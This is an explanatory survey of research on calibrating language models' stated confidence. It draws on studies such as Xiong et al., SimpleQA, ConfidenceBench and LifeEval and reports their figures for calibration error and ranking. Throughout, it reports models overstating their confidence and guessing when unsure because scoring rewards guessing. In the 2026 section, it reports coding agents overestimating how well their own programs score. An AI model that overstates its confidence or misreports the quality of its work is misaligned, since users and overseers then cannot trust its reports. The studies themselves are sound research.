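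On multiple-choice questions, reading the probabilities of the answer letters often works better than asking the model to state a percentage. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared the two methods on MMLU for six open chat models, and letter probabilities had the lower ECE for every model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE was 0.109 for letter probabilities and 0.414 for stated percentages. However, the test put stated percentages at a disadvantage because it asked for a separate confidence in each of the four options, three of which are always wrong. Letter probabilities average about 25% because they add up to roughly 100% across the options, while the four stated percentages don't have to.

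The calibration gap between stated confidence and token probability can also depend on language. On AfriMMLU, a set of exam-style questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. The two were essentially equal in English, so a prompt that works well in English may need to be tested again in other languages.

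With access to token probabilities, one can draw on both methods by averaging the percentages the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. This gave Lin and colleagues a small gain with GPT-3. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) tested the approach with Qwen3 32B on four classification tasks. The weighted average had an AUROC 0.9 points higher than the written number alone and 4.7 points higher than the token probability of the answer.

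## Overconfidence in prompted percentages on reasoning tasks

Tian and colleagues tested stated percentages on factual recall. In the same year, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested them mainly on reasoning questions, and the percentages looked much less trustworthy.

The five models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 70B and Vicuna 13B, a smaller open model built on Meta's LLaMA. They answered eight sets of questions: two of school mathematics (GSM8K and SVAMP), two of everyday reasoning (StrategyQA and a set about sports), and one each on working out dates, counting objects, professional law and business ethics. The plain prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no explanation.

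Most of the stated percentages fell between 80% and 100%, usually on a multiple of five, whether the answer was right or wrong. The table gives averages over the eight sets.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

GPT-4 did best on both measures, but its average AUROC of 0.627 is still close to the 0.5 expected by chance. GSM8K, where GPT-4 reached 0.810, raises that average noticeably. The average over the other seven sets was 0.601, and the AUROC on counting objects was 0.520.

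### GPT-4's constant 100% on GSM8K

The plain prompt gave GPT-4 an ECE of 0.310 on GSM8K. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step before answering, it got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. All the answers then fall in one bin, so the calculation is short:

ECE = |0.936 − 1.00| = 0.064

GPT-4 gave every answer the same confidence, so its AUROC was 0.5, even though its calibration looks good. Of 1,000 such answers, 64 would be wrong, and the stated confidence would not help a user find them. The Brier score is also 0.064, slightly worse than the 0.060 that GPT-4 would have got by stating 93.6% every time.

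A more accurate model can look better calibrated without judging its answers any better. If a model always states 90% confidence, its ECE is 0.40 when it gets half the answers right and 0.05 when it gets 85% right. Roughly this happened when GPT-3.5 reasoned first. The estimates in the last two columns assume that confidence is above accuracy in every bin, in which case average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE.

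| Question set | Accuracy: plain | Accuracy: reasoning | ECE: plain | ECE: reasoning | Confidence: plain | Confidence: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28% | 80% | 0.66 | 0.10 | 94% | 90% |
| Dates | 47% | 73% | 0.48 | 0.23 | 95% | 96% |
| StrategyQA | 66% | 68% | 0.26 | 0.22 | 92% | 90% |
| Professional law | 46% | 52% | 0.44 | 0.37 | 90% | 89% |
| Business ethics | 67% | 61% | 0.23 | 0.30 | 90% | 91% |

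With reasoning, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K nearly tripled, while its average confidence changed by about four points. On business ethics, accuracy fell by 6 points and ECE rose by 0.07. The average AUROC over the five datasets was about 0.56 with either prompt. Accuracy also affects comparisons between models, since part of GPT-4's lower ECE comes from its getting more answers right.

### Three other ways of asking

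Xiong and colleagues also had the model answer a question in one chat, then showed it the question and answer in a new chat and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They tried this because people often spot other people's errors more easily than their own. On GPT-4, this prompt improved on the plain one more consistently than any other, though it requires a second request. The result fits Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's later finding that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) asks for a confidence without having the model produce an answer. This reduced overconfidence and did better than the usual prompts on hard tasks.

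Another method prompts the model for its confidence in each reasoning step and multiplies these values. Five steps at 95% each give 77%, and ten give 60%, so the product depends heavily on how many steps the model uses. Compared with ordinary reasoning, this method raised GPT-3.5's average AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.60 but left its average ECE at about 0.24. Calibration improved on law and got worse on GSM8K, where ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.22.

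The third prompt, borrowed from Tian and colleagues, has the model give several guesses with a probability for each. It raised GPT-3.5's average AUROC to 0.652, the best result from a single reply. Its effect on calibration is less certain because the paper's tables give different figures. The average ECE is 0.178 in two tables, well below the 0.250 from reasoning first, but 0.246 in a third.

Asking GPT-3.5 for several guesses lowered its ECE by lowering its stated confidence. Its accuracy was no higher than with the plain prompt on any of the five sets, and on GSM8K it was 22.8% instead of 28%. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so on GSM8K it was at most 42%, or 63% if the higher ECE is correct, compared with about 94% for the plain prompt. Xiong and colleagues think that such prompts lower ECE largely by raising accuracy, which is a good explanation for prompts that ask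 the model to reason first but can't be right for this one.

### Agreement among five answers

Ranking improved most when the researchers ignored the stated percentages and measured confidence by how often GPT-3.5 gave the same answer. They asked it to reason through each question five times. The next table compares this agreement with the percentage stated in a single reply to the same reasoning prompt.

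| Question set | ECE: stated | ECE: agreement | AUROC: stated | AUROC: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.101 | 0.063 | 0.548 | 0.927 |
| Dates | 0.234 | 0.170 | 0.574 | 0.668 |
| StrategyQA | 0.220 | 0.233 | 0.598 | 0.608 |
| Professional law | 0.397 | 0.260 | 0.522 | 0.656 |
| Business ethics | 0.300 | 0.207 | 0.560 | 0.790 |

On GSM8K, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones very well, although the stated percentages had hardly done so. A model can go wrong in many places in a long calculation, and different errors usually lead to different numbers, so wrong answers seldom agree. StrategyQA's questions are yes-or-no, so wrong answers to the same question always agree, which probably explains why the method added almost nothing there.

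The team also varied the prompt between samples. Rewording the question gave an average AUROC of 0.692, and adding a misleading hint, such as "I vaguely remember the answer is", gave 0.696. Repeating the question unchanged did better, at 0.730. In tests with up to 13 replies, additional samples helped less and less, while the compute required rose in proportion to the number of samples.

### Combining agreement with stated confidence

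Five samples allow only six levels of agreement, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. Stated confidence might allow finer distinctions, so Xiong and colleagues tried two ways of using it alongside agreement.

Avg-Conf weights each reply by the confidence stated in it:

confidence in an answer = stated confidences of the replies that give it ÷ stated confidences of all replies

Suppose three replies answer 12, with confidences of 90%, 90% and 80%, and two answer 15, with 80% and 60%. Plain agreement gives 12 a confidence of 60%, and Avg-Conf gives it 260/400, or 65%. If every reply states the same confidence, the weights cancel and Avg-Conf equals plain agreement. If all five replies give the same answer, Avg-Conf gives it 100%, even if each reply stated only 20%. Avg-Conf can therefore differ from plain agreement only when the replies disagree.

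Pair-Rank starts from replies that each list several guesses, and uses only their order. It gives every answer a probability P, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and chooses them so that

Pr(the model ranks A above B) = P(A) ÷ (P(A) + P(B))

fits the observed rankings as closely as possible. If only two answers ever appear and A comes first in four replies out of five, the best fit gives A 80%. The percentages themselves play no part. The method assumes that a model may put two answers in the right order even when the figures it attaches to them are too high.

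The researchers compared the methods on GPT-4, using the several-guess prompt, five samples and six question sets.

| Method | Average ECE | Average AUROC | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement alone | 0.120 | 0.669 | 0.844 |
| Avg-Conf | 0.115 | 0.669 | 0.410 |
| Pair-Rank | 0.069 | 0.676 | 0.803 |

The paper reports an average ECE of 0.148 for Avg-Conf, but its six individual figures average 0.115. Pair-Rank cut the calibration error by more than 40%. The often repeated figure of 0.028 is the paper's best result, on the sports questions, and is not typical. Avg-Conf had the highest AUROC on five of the six sets, but on GSM8K it ranked answers worse than chance, which cancelled the gain. Avg-Conf was safer on GPT-3.5 with the reasoning prompt, where average AUROC rose from 0.730 for agreement alone to 0.745 and ECE fell from 0.187 to 0.148.

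Xiong and colleagues recommend the several-guess prompt with repeated sampling, followed by Pair-Rank for accurate probabilities or Avg-Conf for finding errors. Their results support the Pair-Rank recommendation better than the Avg-Conf one. The several-guess prompt is a poor choice for arithmetic, because GPT-3.5 got 22.8% of GSM8K right with it and 80.3% when the model reasoned first. They expect repeated sampling to make up for the lost accuracy, but 57 points is a large gap.

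The case for combining stated confidence with agreement is stronger for newer models trained to reason at length. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports four sets of results averaged over models, and the combination had the highest AUROC in all four. In one set, with the most samples, the AUROC was 0.887 for the combination, 0.849 for stated confidence and 0.776 for agreement. Stated confidence beat agreement in three of the four sets, whereas agreement did better with GPT-3.5.

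### Whether models imitate the way people talk

Xiong and colleagues suggest that models state high, round percentages because they imitate people. We need separate explanations for why the percentages are round and why they are high, and there is much better evidence that imitation makes them round than that it makes them high.

People often write round percentages. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted percentages in part of the Pile, a large body of text used to train language models. The counts peaked at multiples of five and ten, with large spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%.

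Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found the same habit in six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. On a scale from 0 to 73, about 20% of the available numbers are multiples of five, but GPT-5.2 chose one 77% of the time. On a scale from 3 to 38, it did so 58% of the time, and all six models sometimes gave figures clearly outside the scale, from about 9% of replies for GPT-5.2 to 21% for Qwen3 30B. A model that only converted its uncertainty to the given scale would have no reason to prefer multiples of five on these scales, so a habit learned from text is a good explanation.

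Because of this clustering, someone who wants to discard doubtful answers has to discard them in large blocks. In one test in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, a user had to reject 39.7% of the examples to get at least 98% accuracy on the rest. Using the probabilities of the digit tokens behind the written number reduced this to 28.1%. Clustering also makes ECE sensitive to the choice of bins. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang got 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. A scale from 0 to 20 lowered average ECE by 0.02 to 0.04 for each of the six models.

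Imitation is a weaker explanation for the high percentages. The Pile also has a spike at 50%, but the models in the 2023 study rarely stated that figure. Many percentages in ordinary text have nothing to do with a speaker's confidence, as in "100% organic" or "95% confidence interval". In 100 uses of "100%", Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto found 44 with a negation, such as "not always 100% reliable", and only 3 that expressed complete certainty. A model that copied these patterns would be unlikely to claim 100% certainty after a wrong answer. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the likely source of the problem is people's own tendency to exaggerate their confidence, which is common, but they did not measure whether the models' exaggeration matches people's.

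One of their experiments is weak evidence against the imitation explanation. They began GPT-3.5's prompt with either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT". A model imitating human speech might be expected to state lower confidence in the cautious role, but the two distributions barely differed. ECE was 0.274 for the confident role and 0.281 for the cautious one. A single sentence may be too weak an instruction to change how the model states its confidence.

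Overconfidence also depends on the format of the reply. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words and in 80% when it gave a number. A general tendency to copy overconfident people would not by itself explain such a large difference.

Post-training may instead explain why the percentages are so high. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared pretrained models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 families with versions trained with RLHF. The pretrained models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and RLHF reversed this. If models only imitated ordinary text, the pretrained versions should have sounded at least as sure as the others. A reward model, which scores replies during RLHF, gave plain statements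 an average of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. The human ratings it was trained on showed a milder bias against doubt and no preference for emphatic certainty. This evidence concerns phrases rather than percentages, but *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF also increased overconfidence in stated confidence.

The two explanations can both be partly right. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) compared how much a model's stated confidence was influenced by training texts about the same subject and by texts that merely express confidence. The texts that merely express confidence sometimes had more influence, as imitation predicts. But post-training increased the influence of texts about the subject in some models and reduced it in others. A cleaner test would be to ask a pretrained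 model and its post-trained version for percentages on the same questions, with the same answers supplied. If the pretrained model stated clearly lower figures, imitation of ordinary text could not explain the difference.

### Why the two 2023 studies seem to disagree

Tian and colleagues concluded that stated percentages were usually better calibrated than answer frequency, while Xiong and colleagues concluded that stated percentages were badly overconfident. Both conclusions can be true. For example, if answer frequency is 30 points too high and the stated percentage is 15 points too high, the stated percentage is better calibrated but still overconfident.

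| | Tian and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Factual recall | Mostly reasoning, with some law and ethics |
| Prompt behind the main finding | Several guesses, each with a probability | One answer with a confidence |
| Standard of comparison | Answer frequency over ten samples | Perfect calibration and chance-level ranking |
| Measure of ranking | Accuracy of the most confident answers | AUROC |

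The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. Tian and colleagues also found large calibration errors when they asked for one guess on harder questions, and both studies report that calibration error is generally lower when a model gives several guesses. The two sets of ECE values aren't strictly comparable, because Tian and colleagues describe theirs as an average of squared gaps between confidence and accuracy.

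The two studies still differ on repeated sampling, which ranked answers much better than stated confidence in the reasoning study but not in the recall study. The difference is probably due to the questions, since calculation errors vary more across samples than mistaken facts do.

Xiong and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities only for GPT-3. Overall, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.522 and token probabilities had one of 0.605. They call this gap narrow, but token probabilities were almost five times as far above chance. Neither method performed well, and the advantage of token probabilities varied by task and prompt. With the several-guess prompt on GSM8K, the token probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.541 for stated confidence. With the reasoning prompt on dates, token probability did worse than chance, at 0.403. GPT-3 also had the least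 informative stated percentages of the five models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would have fared.

Stated percentages can also be less well calibrated than token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured both on the same replies from several models and found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than average token probability. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, was right only 15.7% of the time. Its ECE was already poor for token probability, at 0.497, and worse for stated confidence, at 0.783.

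## OpenAI's SimpleQA test and the calibration of recent models

By late 2024, older trivia sets such as TriviaQA had become too easy for the best models. OpenAI published a harder set, SimpleQA, at the end of October 2024. It has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (the answer is Michio Sugeno).

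To make the questions hard for OpenAI's own models, each writer looked at four answers to a question from those models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. A second person then answered the question independently, and the researchers dropped it if the two people disagreed. A third person answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and the researchers used the results to estimate that about 3% were faulty.

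GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered 42.7% correctly. Their smaller versions, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, answered 8.6% and 8.1% correctly.

### A stated percentage and 100 repeated answers

Wei and colleagues tested the calibration of these four models in two ways. In the first, they asked each model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage, sorted the answers into 15 bins by confidence, and plotted the accuracy in each bin. All four models overstated their confidence by a wide margin, although accuracy rose with confidence. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview better than o1-mini.

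For the second test, they asked each question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency in all four models, and the larger models were again better calibrated. For o1-preview, frequency and accuracy roughly matched, so an answer it gave in 60 of 100 attempts was right about 60% of the time.

How often o1-preview gave the same answer was a better guide to its accuracy than the percentage it stated. Tian and colleagues found the reverse in 2023, most clearly when models gave four guesses with a probability for each, whereas Wei and colleagues asked for only one guess.

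The match may be partly due to how OpenAI counted answers. It grouped replies by matching the text, so "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" would count as different answers. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates. If a model varied its wording, this method would make its answers look less frequent than they were, which would hide some overconfidence.

### Choosing questions that models got wrong

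The way SimpleQA's questions were selected can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions, gets 800 right, and always gives the same answer to the same question. Keeping only questions with at least one wrong answer in four attempts would leave the 200 it gets wrong. On those questions its confidence is still 80%, but its accuracy is zero.

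The result is different if each attempt at a question independently has an 80% chance of being correct. Four attempts would include at least one error on 59% of the questions (1 − 0.8⁴), and a fresh answer to those questions would still be right 80% of the time. The size of the distortion therefore depends on how often a model repeats its mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that large models repeat many of them.

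The distortion should be largest for models similar to those the writers used, but it can affect others too, because different models often fail on the same questions. Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models partly to check that SimpleQA was also difficult for models other than OpenAI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, so the questions are hard for other models too, but this result does not show how much of the measured overconfidence comes from the selection. Measuring that would require a set of equally obscure questions chosen without looking at models' answers.

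SimpleQA is still useful for comparing models on the same questions, but the gap it measures between confidence and accuracy is probably larger than on an ordinary user's questions.

### Rewards for guessing and penalties for errors

An unsure model can also decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 1% of SimpleQA's questions and got 60.8% wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% and got 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o still ranks higher by accuracy because it answered more of the questions correctly (38.2% versus 28.9%).

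In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scoring encourages models to guess. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers want their models to do well on such tests, so they train models that answer even when unsure.

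This accounts for guessing better than it accounts for overstated confidence. A test that marks only the answer gives a model the same credit whether it states 95% or 30% confidence, so it neither rewards nor discourages overconfidence.

Kalai and colleagues propose writing a confidence threshold into each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is

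0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points

If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only if p is above 75%. A model that is 90% likely to be right should answer, because it gains 0.6 points on average. One that is 60% likely to be right would lose 0.6 points on average, so it should say "I don't know". (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay off above 67%.)

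The penalty can change how two models compare. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) summarizes the argument and gives SimpleQA results for two small reasoning models. The last three columns show what each model would score per 100 questions under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | Lose 1 point | Lose 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
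| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

Without a penalty, o4-mini scores slightly higher, although it made almost three times as many errors. With either penalty it scores far lower, and a model that declined every question would beat both. However, neither model was told about these penalties, and either might have answered less often if it had been.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and Wei and colleagues had suggested them for SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty and that established tests should adopt such penalties. Without a stated penalty, the instructions don't specify how cautious a model should be. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, calls tests with a stated penalty "open rubric" evaluations. These tests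 can measure whether a model declines to answer more often when the penalty for errors is larger.

A single threshold reveals little about calibration, because a model behaves the same way at 76% confidence as at 99%. Many thresholds reveal much more. Suppose a test draws its thresholds evenly from 0 to 1, and a model answers whenever its confidence q is above the threshold. Averaged over the thresholds, it earns q if its answer is right and q + ln(1 − q) if it is wrong, so its expected score is

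q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is highest when q equals p. The test therefore works as a proper scoring rule without requiring the model to state a percentage. Kalai and colleagues call the behaviour it rewards behavioural calibration, and they prefer it partly because stated percentages can sound odd, as when a model claims to be 1/365 certain of a birthday. But a user who sees "I don't know" can't tell whether the model had a 5% or a 70% chance of being right.

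### Five models on SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam

In May 2026, Wang, Xiao and colleagues repeated both kinds of calibration test on newer models in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, using SimpleQA, PopQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. HLE's creators also rejected questions that leading models could answer, so its selection can inflate overconfidence in the same way as SimpleQA's.

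The researchers drew 50 answers per question and had GPT-5.4 group them by meaning, so the same date written in different ways counted as one answer. They also corrected for an upward bias in the measured frequency of the most common answer. If a model gives two answers equally often, one will usually appear more often by chance in a small sample. In 25 answers, the more common one will average about 58%, although its true share is 50%. To avoid this, they chose the most common answer from one half of the sample and measured its frequency in the other half. The correction lowered ECE by less than 0.02 for every model on every set.

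| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE: stated | SimpleQA ECE: frequency | HLE accuracy | HLE ECE: stated | HLE ECE: frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.515 | 0.179 | 10.1% | 0.680 | 0.452 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.203 | 0.345 | 20.5% | 0.456 | 0.440 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.377 | 0.172 | 15.1% | 0.792 | 0.523 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.606 | 0.349 | 6.9% | 0.732 | 0.584 |
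| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.602 | 0.512 | 5.3% | 0.814 | 0.675 |

Stated confidence was far too high on HLE for all five models. Answer frequency had a lower ECE than stated confidence in 12 of the 15 pairings of model and question set, including all five on HLE. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA and PopQA, and Mistral Large on PopQA, though Mistral's two scores were nearly tied. On SimpleQA, Claude's most common answer made up 84% of its replies on average but was right only 48% of the time, so its stated percentages were closer to its accuracy.

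The stated figures may overstate some models' confidence. Wang and colleagues averaged the confidence in all 50 replies and counted any confidence they could not read as 100%. If a model stated 60% in four-fifths of its replies and gave no readable figure in the rest, its recorded average would be 68%. They do not report how many replies were unreadable, so readers cannot correct the table for this. The average also includes confidence stated in answers other than the one they marked. The results for Claude on HLE come from 1,486 questions, compared with more than 2,000 for each of the other models, so the comparison between companies is not exact.

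### ConfidenceBench

Claude Opus 4.6 looks very different in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 test of 15 models. The test has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 of each of four kinds. The first kind requires the model to imagine moving objects, such as a marble in an upturned mug with a hole in it. The second asks for precise calculations, and the third for a particular word in a well-known book. The fourth asks about facts that a model cannot know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

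Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The last column below shows the Brier score each would have got by always stating its overall accuracy.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
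| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The researchers compare these scores with 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Five of the 15 models did worse. The constant in the last column is a better test of whether confidence was informative. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Claude's is 0.08 better than its constant and Gemini's is only 0.04 better. More of Gemini's good score comes from answering more questions correctly. The volunteer gained the most from varying their confidence, though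 one person is too few to generalize from.

The four kinds of question make this easier than it would be on a more uniform test. Most models found the calculations easy but had to guess on the unknowable questions, so a model could improve its Brier score just by recognizing the kind of question. Models were too cautious on the unknowable questions, often stating 25% although they were right more often than that, perhaps because the wrong options were less plausible than the question writer intended.

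Claude Opus 4.6's calibration depended heavily on the test. It was underconfident on all four kinds of question, but its expected calibration error (ECE) on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was 0.456. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on both tests.

The two studies handle unreadable replies differently, which complicates comparisons between them. Wang and colleagues counted a missing confidence as 100%, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced the reply with a random answer at 25% confidence, which is calibrated by design. The difference matters most for GPT-5 Nano, which gave no usable answer to 18.7% of questions, often because it declined to reproduce text from a copyrighted book.

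### Overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for it in 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Across six sets of questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%. On multiple-choice science and reading questions, which were much easier for them, all except the small Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident.

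These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses the age at which the person will die. It also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the actual probability for each guess from official US life tables, so they could compare a stated 60% with the true figure for that question instead of estimating it from how often such answers were right.

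With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, when the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, it averaged 80.5%, when the true probability was 92.0%. The models' confidence rose as the task became easier, but by less than the true probability did.

Any forecaster who varies confidence too little will show this pattern. Suppose a forecaster's confidence moves by only k points for each point of change in accuracy:

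confidence = average confidence + k × (accuracy − average accuracy)

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

overconfidence = average overconfidence + (1 − k) × (average accuracy − accuracy)

If k is below 1, overconfidence must grow as questions become harder. From the hardest to the easiest LifeEval questions, accuracy rises by 82.4 points and confidence by 46.3, so k is about 0.56.

The 11 models, weighted equally, were overconfident by about 7 points on LifeEval as a whole. That leaves about 17 of the 25 points of overconfidence on the hardest questions to be explained by the lack of variation. On the easiest questions, the lack of variation lowers confidence by about 19 points relative to accuracy, which turns the general overconfidence of 7 points into an underconfidence of almost 12. This underconfidence can be explained without a special tendency to give low confidence on easy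 questions.

Models differed greatly in how much they adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the question. Michael and colleagues measured how fast each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A model that guesses ages well but always states the same confidence would have a slope of 1, and one that adjusts fully would have a slope of 0. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence changed almost not at all with difficulty. The six chat models averaged 0.73, and the five reasoning models averaged 0.17. The reasoning models also had a much lower ECE on LifeEval, 0.037 compared with 0.150, even though the two groups guessed ages about equally well.

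A perfectly calibrated model can also show the effect. Suppose a model answers 90% of one group of questions correctly and 30% of another equally large group, but can't tell the groups apart. If it states 60% every time, it is calibrated over the whole set. A researcher who splits the questions by how often models get them right will find it 30 points overconfident on the hard group and 30 points underconfident on the easy one. SimpleQA and HLE are susceptible to this problem because their makers used models' errors to select the questions.

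LifeEval avoids this problem because each question gives the age, sex and margin that determine its difficulty. A model that states 34% instead of 10% has failed to use information it was given. But LifeEval is an unusual task, and on most factual questions a model can't judge the difficulty as directly from the wording.

### Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and other models from 2026

Results on several more specialized tests of newer models also vary with difficulty. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a simple quiz about charts and a harder task of finding facts in a folder of financial documents. On the quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time. On the documents, it still stated about 98%, but it was right 82.9% of the time when the folder held only the relevant files and 78.9% when irrelevant ones were mixed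 in. The document task has only 41 questions, so the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy is uncertain. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97.1% of the time on the quiz but stated only 89.3% confidence.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both did well at judging whether a portrait was real or made by AI. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares models' stated confidence with their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on real portraits and on generated ones. Most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, one by 29 points. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was only 0.1 points above its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points below. Their Brier scores of 0.073 and 0.070 were better than any from June, so the improvement was not limited to average confidence.

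Newer coding agents can overestimate or underestimate their own work. *AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to predict how programs they had written would score on hidden tests. These predictions are estimates of quality rather than probabilities of being right. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted scores about 20 points too high on average, and their predictions had little relation to their actual scores on each task. Claude Opus 5 usually predicted too low a score, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it predicted 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

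On very hard problems, a low calibration error can be almost meaningless. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models for proofs in theoretical computer science and their confidence in each one. An external verifier accepted only 2.3% of Claude Opus 4.8's proofs at one of its higher reasoning settings, and the model's calibration error was 2.0%. As the paper points out, a model could get such a result by stating about 2% confidence for every proof. GPT-5.6 Sol had 15.6% of its proofs accepted at the same setting, with a calibration error of 4.3%. With maximum reasoning, its acceptance rate rose to 18.1%, but its calibration error also rose, to 10.8%.

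GPT-5.6 Sol was far more overconfident about problems it chose itself. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked the Ultra version to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving in one or two sessions. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. For the remaining 87, the model's average stated chance was 61.7%, but it solved 9 (10.3%) over almost three weeks. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas stating 10.3% for every problem would have given 0.093.

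Unlike SimpleQA's selection, this one depended on the model's own confidence and not on whether it had failed on the problems. If its estimates had been calibrated across all open problems, about 60% of those it rated at 60% would still have been solvable after this selection. The overconfidence is therefore real for problems the model rated above 50%, though we can't tell from the study how it would have rated the ones it left out.

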